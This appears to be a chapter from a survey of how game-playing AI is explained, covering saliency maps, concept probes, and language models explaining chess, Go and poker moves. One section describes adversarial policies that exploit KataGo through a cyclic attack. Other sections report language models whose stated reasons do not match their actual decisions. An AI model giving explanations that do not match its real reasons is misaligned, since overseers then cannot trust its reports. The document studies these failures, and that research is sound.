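Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers use saliency maps to explain programs that play Atari video games. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the program was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some seemed impossible to refute, such as one that a program had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

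Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and according to a well-known account, trained programs learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map highlighted the tunnel. If the program recognised tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere should be highlighted too, but the highlighting weakened when the researchers moved the wall of bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved it to the right. It also wasn't preserved when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where things were on the screen.

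Their other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the program was using the score to find its way around. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 samples. These changes affected how much reward the program collected, usually because it died early, but the highlighting of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The score mattered to the program, but the researchers could not tell from the maps in which conditions it played well and in which it played badly.

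The third explanation was that the program watches for nearby enemies, because the saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between distance and highlighting for the five enemies. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by experiment.

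These maps measured the effect of altering pixels, mostly by small changes or blurring that can produce pictures that would never occur in play. Removing a chess piece changes the game itself, so the results may not fully carry over to chess. But removing a piece can be what Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention, one that changes more than intended. Taking a queen off the board removes its attacks, its protection of other pieces and nine pawns' worth of material, and it opens the lines the queen blocked.

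Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested saliency maps on a board game, Breakthrough, in which the first player to get a piece to the far side wins. He trained an AlphaZero-style program on a board of six rows by five columns and used seven methods to explain its value network. Three of the methods need only outputs: removing one piece at a time, Shapley sampling, and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the evaluations of many altered positions. The other four also use the network's internal arithmetic. For 10,000 positions, he removed the piece that a method ranked highest, had the program play the game out against itself, and compared the results with those of the untouched positions. He did the same for the piece ranked lowest. These are some of the results for positions that the network rated as even, in which the player to move won 51% of games when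 Pálsson removed nothing:

| Method | Wins without the top-ranked piece | Wins without the bottom-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Simple gradient | 49% | 52% |

The simple gradient estimates how the evaluation would respond to a tiny change in each input number. Its top-ranked pieces hardly mattered, which makes sense because a board never contains a tiny fraction of a piece. The other methods found pieces the program depended on. Removing the bottom-ranked piece sometimes helped. Pálsson's explanation is that a player with fewer pieces may be better at avoiding positions where every move does damage.

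Removing one piece at a time gave the largest drop, but this test favours that method, which ranks pieces by nearly the same procedure. Pálsson also took positions in which the player to move was a slight favourite and removed that player's pieces one by one, starting with those each method ranked least important. The win rate stayed up longest with the rankings from LIME and Shapley sampling, while the one-at-a-time method and the simple gradient were clearly worse. The one-at-a-time method also gave little weight to pieces that were about to win the game in four moves, counting both sides' moves.

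This makes LIME and Shapley sampling the safer choices for ranking pieces. But Pálsson's tests measure how much the pieces matter for the result of the game, while the maps are supposed to explain the value network. If the network misjudged a position, an accurate map of its mistake would do badly in these tests. He also cites an experiment in which people used saliency maps to judge which concepts had mattered to an image classifier. They were right only 52% of the time, although they felt very confident.

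### An unexpected weakness in KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found positions that would have been an excellent test of whether anyone could predict KataGo's play. They trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, and the opponents won more than 97% of their games by getting it to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well. KataGo was using search and playing at superhuman strength, so this was a more serious failure than its early pass without search.

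The best-known version is the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small, secure group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo behaves as though the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved, and losing so many stones at once decides the game.

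Wang and colleagues report that human experts can also carry out the attack without help from a computer and consistently beat superhuman programs. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, so the weakness is unlikely to come from KataGo's particular parameters or from the Go features that Wu built into it.

The cause of this weakness is still unclear. One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. To judge whether a large ring is in danger, such a network has to pass information around it in small steps. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It also trained KataGo on positions built by hand to contain the attack and, separately, against a series of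 new attackers. Newly trained opponents beat all three versions, so neither the convolutional design nor a simple lack of training examples can be the whole cause.

The researchers had expected the weakness to be relatively easy to fix in Go, since the programs are far stronger than people on average and Go has no conflict between playing well normally and resisting attacks. One defended program withstood the original attack but lost to a slight variant of it, from an attacker that needed only 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The extra training had apparently improved the program's handling of certain rings without giving it a general way to judge them.

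A year after Filan's challenge, it turned out that KataGo could not reliably recognise a danger that an ordinary club player can see. None of the earlier accounts of Go programs discussed here had led anyone to expect this. Expert commentary was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it draws on games between strong players, who have no reason to build such rings. A saliency map might have helped if someone had already had the right position. Removing the attacker's outer stones should make the ring much safer, so a map that scored those stones close to zero would have been a warning. Wang and colleagues found the positions by training an opponent, without using any explanation of how KataGo judges groups.

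The attack showed that KataGo tends to leave a ring of its own stones undefended. This explanation describes only the program's behaviour, but it predicts mistakes in new games well enough for people to use it to win. It doesn't identify the computation that goes wrong, and the failed repairs suggest that fixing the weakness will require knowing which computation that is.

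## Can a language model say why a move was chosen?

A saliency map colours squares and the cyclic attack exposes a habit, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a fluent reason in words for any move. When the move comes from another program, such as Stockfish, the language model usually receives that program's scores and best lines but none of the computation that produced them. When the language model plays the game itself, the same network produces both the move and the explanation, so the explanation could at least draw on whatever caused the move.

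### Commentary on an engine's moves

Commentary can fail by misdescribing the board, regardless of the engine's reasons for the move. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to explain 325 chess moves to an intermediate player. They split each commentary into small claims and had GPT-5.4 check these with chess tools, including Stockfish and code that lists the squares a piece attacks. One claim was that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to infiltrate along the e-file. The queen does reach the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn blocks the file.

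Without access to the tools while writing, the models' error rates on checkable facts ranged from 10.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 55.5% (the small Qwen3-8B). GPT-5.4's error rate was 22.0%, and it fell to 9.2% with tools. Of 265 moves, 41 were clearly bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves without tools, mostly the wrong ones, and 43 with tools, including all 41 bad ones. But it mentioned only 44% of the ideas that expert annotators had found important, with or without tools. The best result, from Gemini with tools, was 61%.

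The true error rates are probably higher. Four club-level players reviewed a sample of the verdicts and nearly always agreed that rejected claims were wrong, but they often found mistakes in claims the checker had accepted. Judging the prose as a whole works even worse. Hebbar and colleagues took 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checked facts were false. An earlier method, which uses a language model to score commentaries, gave 40% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

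An engine therefore makes commentary more accurate about the position. But the language model chooses which facts to mention, so the engine may not have relied on them.

### Turning an engine's strategy into words

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) set a more practical standard: a description should let a player carry out the engine's strategy. They define a strategy as a rule that assigns a move to every position, and treat Stockfish's best move as the correct one. Since no text could cover every position, they use puzzles a few moves long, in which the solver makes the first and last moves.

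Their method first selects which of the engine's lines to describe. For the solver, it keeps only Stockfish's best move. The opponent typically has about 35 legal replies, and the method keeps the three that Stockfish ranks highest. It then adds the solver's best answer to each reply and continues like this to the end of the puzzle. If the solver moves twice and the opponent once, the tree has seven moves: the first move, three replies and three answers.

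A language model, either OpenAI's o3 or the open model gpt-oss-120b, received the position and the tree, with an instruction to describe the strategy briefly so that another player could follow it. In some runs, theme keywords that Lichess players had attached to the puzzle, such as "fork", replaced or accompanied the tree. In others, the model criticised and rewrote its own description over three rounds.

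To measure usefulness, Cui and colleagues gave the description to a player and had the player solve the puzzle. Someone who has understood only the main line may go wrong as soon as the opponent does something else. The test therefore tries Stockfish's three top replies to each move, asks for the player's response to all of them, and continues with the reply that the player handled worst. At the end, Stockfish evaluates the position. The score converts the solver's advantage c, in hundredths of a pawn, to a number between 0 and 1:

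1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of three pawns gives 0.75. These are average scores over 100 puzzles, with language models as the players:

| What the player received besides the position | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Theme keywords | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| o3's description, written from keywords only | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| The engine's tree | 0.85 | 0.60 |
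| o3's description of the tree | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| The same description after revision | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Stockfish scores 0.88. The descriptions conveyed most of the information in the tree, and they grow much more slowly than the tree as more replies are added. Keywords did not help o3, presumably because a player who reads "fork" knows what to look for but not what to play. Revision helped when o3 was the writer, but when gpt-oss-120b revised its own descriptions of the tree, o3's score as a player fell from 0.80 to 0.68.

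The researchers also recruited 30 university students, most of them with online ratings between beginner level and 2000. The students solved 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics, 10 without help, 10 with the book's solution and 10 with o3's description. Against the engine's best defence, they scored 0.45 without help, 0.57 with the book and 0.60 with o3, compared with 0.72 for perfect play. In the version of the test with three replies, they scored 0.44, 0.53 and 0.51. Both kinds of text helped, but scores varied so much between students that the small differences between the book and o3 may mean little. When o3 was the player, its own descriptions led to higher scores than the book's solutions in both versions, so a language model is an imperfect substitute for a human reader.

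Many of the descriptions contained errors. In one puzzle, Black's only legal capture is to take a rook on d6 with the king. Both writers recommended illegal queen captures when working from keywords. With the tree, o3 recommended the right move but called the rook a knight. The first draft by gpt-oss-120b described the same capture as leading to a favourable position, but its final revision called Black's game "essentially lost". For longer puzzles, the writers sometimes left out whole branches.

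A player may also fail to follow a good description. In xiangqi (Chinese chess), o3 scored only 0.45 when given the engine's full tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.65. Carrying out the listed moves would have brought it close to that maximum. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 uses the tree as a hint and otherwise chooses moves itself.

### What a useful description is faithful to

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. Players with a description of the tree did much better than players without one, even when the opponent left the main line, which is some evidence that the descriptions are faithful. But the score depends on the final position, not on whether the player chose the engine's moves. o3's descriptions raised the weaker player's score from 0.20 to 0.48 even when o3 wrote from keywords only and had seen none of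 the engine's moves. The researchers attribute this partly to moves that o3 added itself. A description can therefore be useful without conveying the engine's strategy.

The test provides no evidence about Stockfish's internal computation. The tree lists moves without reasons, and o3 would have had the same material if Leela had produced the same tree. The reason o3 gives, that the king's capture removes White's main attacker, is its own. Because o3 got the piece wrong but the move right, a player could get a perfect score by following its explanation without learning anything true about why Stockfish prefers the move.

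### A writer with access to Leela's activations

A language model can be given an engine's internal activations as well as its output. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a Leela network so that the language model can use the activations of every Leela layer as it writes. Their system, QUEEN, chooses its own move and explains it. QUEEN is a very strong player but not a superhuman one. From 32 games against other programs, they estimate its Lichess rating at 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster at blitz, 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

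QUEEN first learned to explain moves from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for 15,000 positions. It then trained for seven rounds on its own analysis. In each round, it explained the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. The researchers discarded the merged explanation if Stockfish rated its main line worse than the old explanation's. This procedure favours explanations with good moves, but it does not check whether the reasons match anything in Leela's activations or in QUEEN's own.

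Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that QUEEN merely copies Leela's move and attaches a post hoc explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, which makes simple copying unlikely. But a program can choose a move independently and still give a false reason for it. In the example printed in the paper, QUEEN names the best move before discussing the opponent's reply and the follow-up. A language model writes from left to right, so the later sentences cannot have influenced the first mention of the move. They might still report something the network had already computed, which an intervention on the relevant activations could test.

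QUEEN was also not the best at explaining moves, despite its strength as a player. GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and its own 3.61. The judge may have favoured its own explanations, and Hebbar and colleagues' results show that such scores are weak evidence. But Bhaskar and colleagues accept that the weakness is real, and suggest that false descriptions of tactical patterns remain after the merging step.

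### Language models explaining their own bets

Poker allows a more direct check of stated reasons, because simple arithmetic gives a sensible action to compare them with. In Texas Hold'em, players have two private cards each and bet as up to five shared cards appear. A simulation can estimate a player's equity, the chance of winning the hand. The pot odds are the share of the resulting pot that the player must add to stay in. If a player must add 10 to a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167.

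In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) compared language models' poker decisions with a reference rule much simpler than optimal poker. The rule is to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played against copies of themselves. In the main runs, they chose the reference action in only 49% to 61% of decisions, depending on the model and its instructions. Nothing in the study suggests superhuman play, although agreement with the rule does not measure strength against people.

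Wang first asked whether the models carry out the decisions they state. When a simple program guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, Haiku's actions appeared to contradict its stated decisions 26.4% of the time. When Haiku had to write its decision on a separate line, the figure was 0.7%. Most of the apparent contradictions were the program's mistakes, because it often picked the wrong action from a text that mentioned several.

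The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write out its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 complete answers, and Wang could classify 653 of those departures. Of these, 38% came from misjudged equity, 29% were borderline, and in the remaining third Haiku's decision contradicted the rule it had written. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, for which the rule prescribes a raise, but it called because its hand had only "marginal strength".

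Nearly all of these contradictions (99.5%) were on the cautious side, so they were not random. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved them, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely made this mistake, and its errors came mostly from poor estimates of equity.

In the contradictory cases, the stated rule cannot fully explain the decision, because it leads to a different action. But Wang had supplied the rule in the instructions, and Haiku copied it out. These cases may therefore show a failure to follow instructions more than a false report of reasons, and the remark about marginal strength could even give the real reason. When the rule and the decision agree, we also don't know whether Haiku used the rule.

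*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how explanations change as a hand becomes more complicated. Six language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, played against one another and five simple rule-based players, though the study did not try to rank their playing strength. Before each action, the model wrote its reasons. Other language models then judged whether these reasons were consistent with the action and with facts such as the pot odds, and a fixed set of rules provided a second check.

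| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to language models | Rationalised, according to fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

"Rationalised" here means that an explanation contained contradictions or implausible reasons, or left out important beliefs. Explanations clearly got worse by this standard once shared cards appeared. But a model that misunderstood poker and accurately reported its reasoning would also give implausible reasons. The fixed rules flagged all 278 actions classed as high-risk, which suggests that the flags depended on the action as well as the explanation. The researchers also found that the language-model judges became less reliable in the later stages. The results therefore show that explanations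 of harder decisions fit the facts less well, but not how often the stated reasons differed from the real ones.

### Evidence that stated reasons matter

The same study provides some of the best evidence that what a model has written down can affect its decisions. Each model kept a profile of every opponent that rated traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed one of these ratings and had the model decide again in the same situation. The action changed in about 26% of cases, and nearly 90% of the changes were in the expected direction. The intervention changed a stored belief that the model reads before deciding, not its explanation of the decision.

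In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose in every round to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores more in any single round, but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The models played against classic strategies and one another, without knowing when a match would end, and wrote almost 32,000 reasons for their moves. They were competitive with the classic strategies, though the study did not compare them with people. Before defecting in one match, Gemini wrote that its opponent had defected twice and that the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round.

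Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not have found the right moves in the literature they were trained on, because the matches were too new and too uncertain. They conclude that the written reasoning is integral to the decisions, not a by-product. This is possible, since the instructions asked for the reasons before the move. But ruling out memory shows only that the models worked something out, which they could have done in their activations while producing the text alongside. A better test is to shorten the reasoning or insert a mistake before the model gives its answer. According to Wang, researchers have done this for other tasks.

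Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other decisions. They gave 18 language models short descriptions, for example of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. An observer then predicted the model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and B the accuracy with it, the score is

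(B − A) / (1 − A)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors and scores 0.30 (0.06/0.20). Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations helped on average. The observers were five language models, not people, and the tasks were not games.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 family's own explanations scored 0.359 and the replacements 0.317. Across the five families tested, a model's own explanations scored 0.017 to 0.043 higher. This small but consistent advantage suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first model's computation, so a good score is weak evidence that an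 explanation describes that computation.

In the models for which Mayne and colleagues list figures, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle could not have been the whole reason for its first decision.

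### Good predictions from a false reason

An explanation can predict decisions well and still be wrong about what causes them. Suppose a chess program castles whenever castling is legal, regardless of king safety, but always explains that castling makes the king safer. Suppose also that this is true in 95 of 100 positions where castling is legal. An observer who believes the explanation will expect the program to castle in those 95 positions and do something else in the other five, and will be right 95 times. If the observer would have been right only 60 times without the explanation, the explanation scores 0.35/0.40, or 0.875, by Mayne and colleagues' formula, close to the maximum.

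An explanation can also be true but unhelpful. For example, a full record of the network's arithmetic would not help an observer who sees only the board.

The false explanation fails in the five positions where castling exposes the king, because the program castles anyway. An observer who draws test positions from ordinary games may see few like these. Researchers with access to the network's activations don't need such positions, because if they changed the activations that represent king safety, the program would still castle.

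## Does a human concept found inside a network show how it decides?

Researchers who want to change the activations that represent king safety must first find them, usually with a probe. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for 209 human chess concepts in AlphaZero, in every layer and at many points during its training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so they might have found none. If its activations had been unrelated to human concepts, even a faithful explanation of its moves might not have helped people much.

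### How concept probing works

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while mobility gives a score that depends on how many squares the pieces attack. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including king safety, threats and the total score. They programmed the other 116 themselves, including forks, pins and many details of pawn structure.

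The procedure begins with code that labels up to 100,000 positions from human games with the value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, half of the positions have it and half don't, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers then run the network on every position and record the activations of one layer. Finally, they look for a weighted sum of these activations that comes close to the labels, by making this quantity as small as possible:

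(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

- N is the number of positions, zₙ is the list of activations for position n, and cₙ is the label of that position.
- w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant, so w · zₙ + b is the probe's prediction.
- λ sets the size of a penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse.

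For yes-or-no concepts, an S-shaped function also squeezes the prediction into the range from 0 to 1.

The probe is deliberately simple because a layer's activations still contain the pieces' locations, and a powerful probe could work out the concept from these by itself. Its success would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the network had learned.

The researchers test the finished probe on 30,000 new positions. For concepts with many possible values, the score is

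r² = 1 − Σ (c − prediction)² / Σ (c − average)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average value scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers minus 1, so a probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

Two controls help to interpret the result. In one, the researchers use random numbers as labels to check that the probe cannot fit just anything. In the other, they fit the same probe to the network's input instead of its activations. A layer cannot add information about the position, but it can make information already in the input easier to read. For example, a simple count of each side's pieces is as easy to read from the input as from any layer, so a perfect score for it is not evidence of anything AlphaZero has learned.

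### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Many of the concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from its input. Stockfish's total score could barely be read from the network early in training. The r² for this score began to climb after about 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers. The r² for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

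Accuracy also varied with depth, rising over the first several layers for concepts such as check and the capture of a queen. This fits the network's design, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a long bishop move takes several layers to work out. Accuracy for a threat of mate (whether the opponent could give mate at once if allowed to move) rose throughout the network, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign of at least one move of look-ahead.

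In well-trained networks, Stockfish's measures of threats and material difference were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. Probing cannot show whether the later layers used the information and discarded it or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

Some concepts were hard to read everywhere, especially those about pawns. One was the number of a player's pawns that stand on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. AlphaZero may have no use for this number, but the probe could also have missed it. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with a separate activation for each square that is positive when the enemy queen stands there and can be taken. Together, these activations would show whether the queen can be taken on any square, but a sparse probe might keep only the weights for the squares where queens are most often taken.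 Pawns are numerous and spread over the board, so the sparsity penalty may affect pawn concepts the most.

A probe's mistakes can also be informative. The researchers looked at the most extreme errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 cases where the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can leave this out because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the capture.

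The researchers also compared concepts with AlphaZero's output by fitting a weighted sum of concept values to the value network's estimates. Material began to matter at around 16,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to matter at 32,000 or later. When the researchers used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the piece values given in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps.

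Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, reached a similar conclusion from the games. Before he saw any of these results, he received 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and the version at 32,000 steps had mastered it. He thought the later versions differed mainly in how well they judged king safety and whether an attack would succeed.

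Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the versions played 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences are small, and the paper calls them circumstantial evidence.

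His assessment supports the order in which the concepts appeared, but it is based on the network's play and doesn't show how the network uses them. The openings suggest that these concepts leave much of the choice of move undecided. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, networks from two training runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence, while networks from two other runs gave it less than 8% and preferred a pawn move. According to chess theory, the two moves differ little in quality, so networks with much the same human concepts could easily settle on either.

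To look beyond their own list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations down into 36 recurring patterns without using labels. One pattern in the third layer seems to show how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained, and the researchers describe their results as "far from a complete understanding" of AlphaZero.

### Words from Go players and concepts from Stockfish

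Many ideas in Go are too vague to define in code, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from human comments. They collected 9,524 full-size games in which volunteers had commented on the moves of weaker players, with 458,182 comments in all. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained a probe to predict from a policy network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term.

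They probed a network that had learned to imitate players from 228,000 games and reached about 1900 Elo on a Go server, the level of a good amateur. They also probed ELF OpenGo, a much stronger network that replicates AlphaZero. The score was again the area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5. "Pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating capture, scored 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo. "Atari", a threat to capture, scored only 0.69 and 0.73, partly because commentators often don't mention obvious threats.

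Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. They were easiest to predict from the later layers. Simple patterns that code can detect, such as a row of four stones, were easiest to predict from the early layers, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers contain abstractions similar to those that players talk about.

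The control words also show how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. "Opponents" isn't a Go concept, but it scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. This is presumably because it tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position, which the probe can recognise. The two networks' scores were also almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so they reveal little about why ELF OpenGo is so much stronger than the amateur-level network. Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that either network uses the concepts to choose its moves.

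Stockfish allows a more direct comparison because version 14.1 contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network that had replaced it for serious play. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, evaluated 100,000 positions with both. A weighted sum of the concepts in the hand-written evaluation accounted for less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

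They then used Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts. Material contributed 0.573 to the hand-written evaluation and 0.412 to the network's. King safety fell by a much larger proportion, from 0.086 to 0.019, while passed pawns rose slightly, from 0.045 to 0.055. The contributions should sum to the share of variation explained, but for the network they sum to about 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with "less than half". By either figure, the old concepts leave much of the network's evaluation unexplained.

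The probe results were similar. Every concept was easier to read after the network's first layer than from its input, but king safety and threats remained among the hardest. Pálsson and Björnsson also examined positions where the network and the hand-written evaluation favoured opposite sides. The network often recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without search. The hand-written evaluation tended to exaggerate the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king.

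They infer that the network has found a better way of judging king safety, which seems likely because it handles attacks on the king well. But they have shown only that the old definition fits the network badly. The computation that replaced it is still unknown. Someone who saw only the poor fit might have concluded that the best chess program of its day neglected king safety.

### Why a readable concept may play no part in the decision

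Suppose that the last layer of a tiny network contains only two numbers. The first is White's lead in material, in pawns. The second is 1 if White controls an open file and 0 if not. The network computes its evaluation like this:

evaluation = 0.2 × first number + 0 × second number

If White is two pawns ahead and controls an open file, the two numbers are (2, 1) and the evaluation is 0.4. A probe with weights of 0 and 1 detects the open file correctly in every new position we try. But changing the second number from 1 to 0 leaves the evaluation at 0.4, so the network represents the open file without using it. Changing the first number from 2 to 0 instead lowers the evaluation to 0.

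Comparing a concept with the network's output may not show whether the network uses that concept. If players who control open files also tend to be ahead in material, the evaluation will be higher on average when the file is open. A weighted sum fitted to the evaluations would then give weight to the open file, unless material was also included as a concept. McGrath and colleagues included several concepts at once when they studied the value network, but this protects only against confusion with the concepts they listed.

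A real network can contain information that it doesn't use at a given point. Each layer of AlphaZero's network adds its results to a copy of the previous layer's activations, so information can pass through many layers without affecting anything. Some of it may affect the move probabilities but not the value estimate, or the other way round. A probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if they come from the same kind of games.

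### Are the most readable concepts the most important?

Pálsson tested how well a probe's accuracy indicates a concept's importance. He removed every position with a particular concept from the training data, such as positions where only one player has two bishops, and trained a version of Stockfish's network on the rest. Each version trained this way then played 9,000 games against the regular one, and he used the loss in playing strength to measure the concept's importance.

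| Concept missing from the training data | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are 3 to 4 points, so the last concept, which he made up to be irrelevant, could have no effect.

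Pálsson then probed the regular network for all six concepts. He found what he calls a moderate correlation between the probes' accuracy and the loss in Elo points, between 0.68 and 0.73 depending on the type of probe. Accuracy was highest for the queen and lowest for the dark-square pawns, as one would hope. But it was almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered the Elo rating twice as much.

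The correlation of 0.73 comes from only six concepts, so its 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The result is consistent with either almost no relation between accuracy and importance or a very close one. The counterexample of the pair of bishops and the pair of knights is more convincing than the estimated correlation.

Probing the altered networks gave even clearer evidence that a network may not use a concept that a probe can find in it. When a concept had been missing from the training data, probe accuracy dropped noticeably for the queen and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. A network trained without examples of an advantage in knights could hardly have learned what that advantage is worth, yet a probe could still detect the advantage, probably because the network keeps track of the pieces anyway.

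The drop in accuracy was a better guide to importance, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92. Pálsson recommends this comparison where possible. Its practical use is limited, because anyone who has trained the second network can measure importance directly by having it play against the first. He also acknowledges that removing positions may take away other useful knowledge.

A low probe score can be as misleading as a high one. Pálsson trained another network to compress the 768 numbers that describe a chess position into 32, and then reconstruct the position. It succeeded almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. But as training continued, a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum, became worse at detecting the queen from those numbers. A small neural network used as a probe did not get worse. This makes it difficult to choose a probe, because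 a more powerful one is also more likely to compute a concept itself rather than read it from the network.

Another way to find out whether a program uses a concept is to test it on positions where only a player that uses the concept will find the right move. Pálsson describes a study by Charles Lovering and colleagues that did this with an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. During training, the program with search began to pass these tests before probes could read the concepts from its network, so the full player used knowledge that its network did not yet contain.

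### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Changing the second number could settle the two-number example. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment on a small language model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any line of enemy discs enclosed between it and another of the player's discs.

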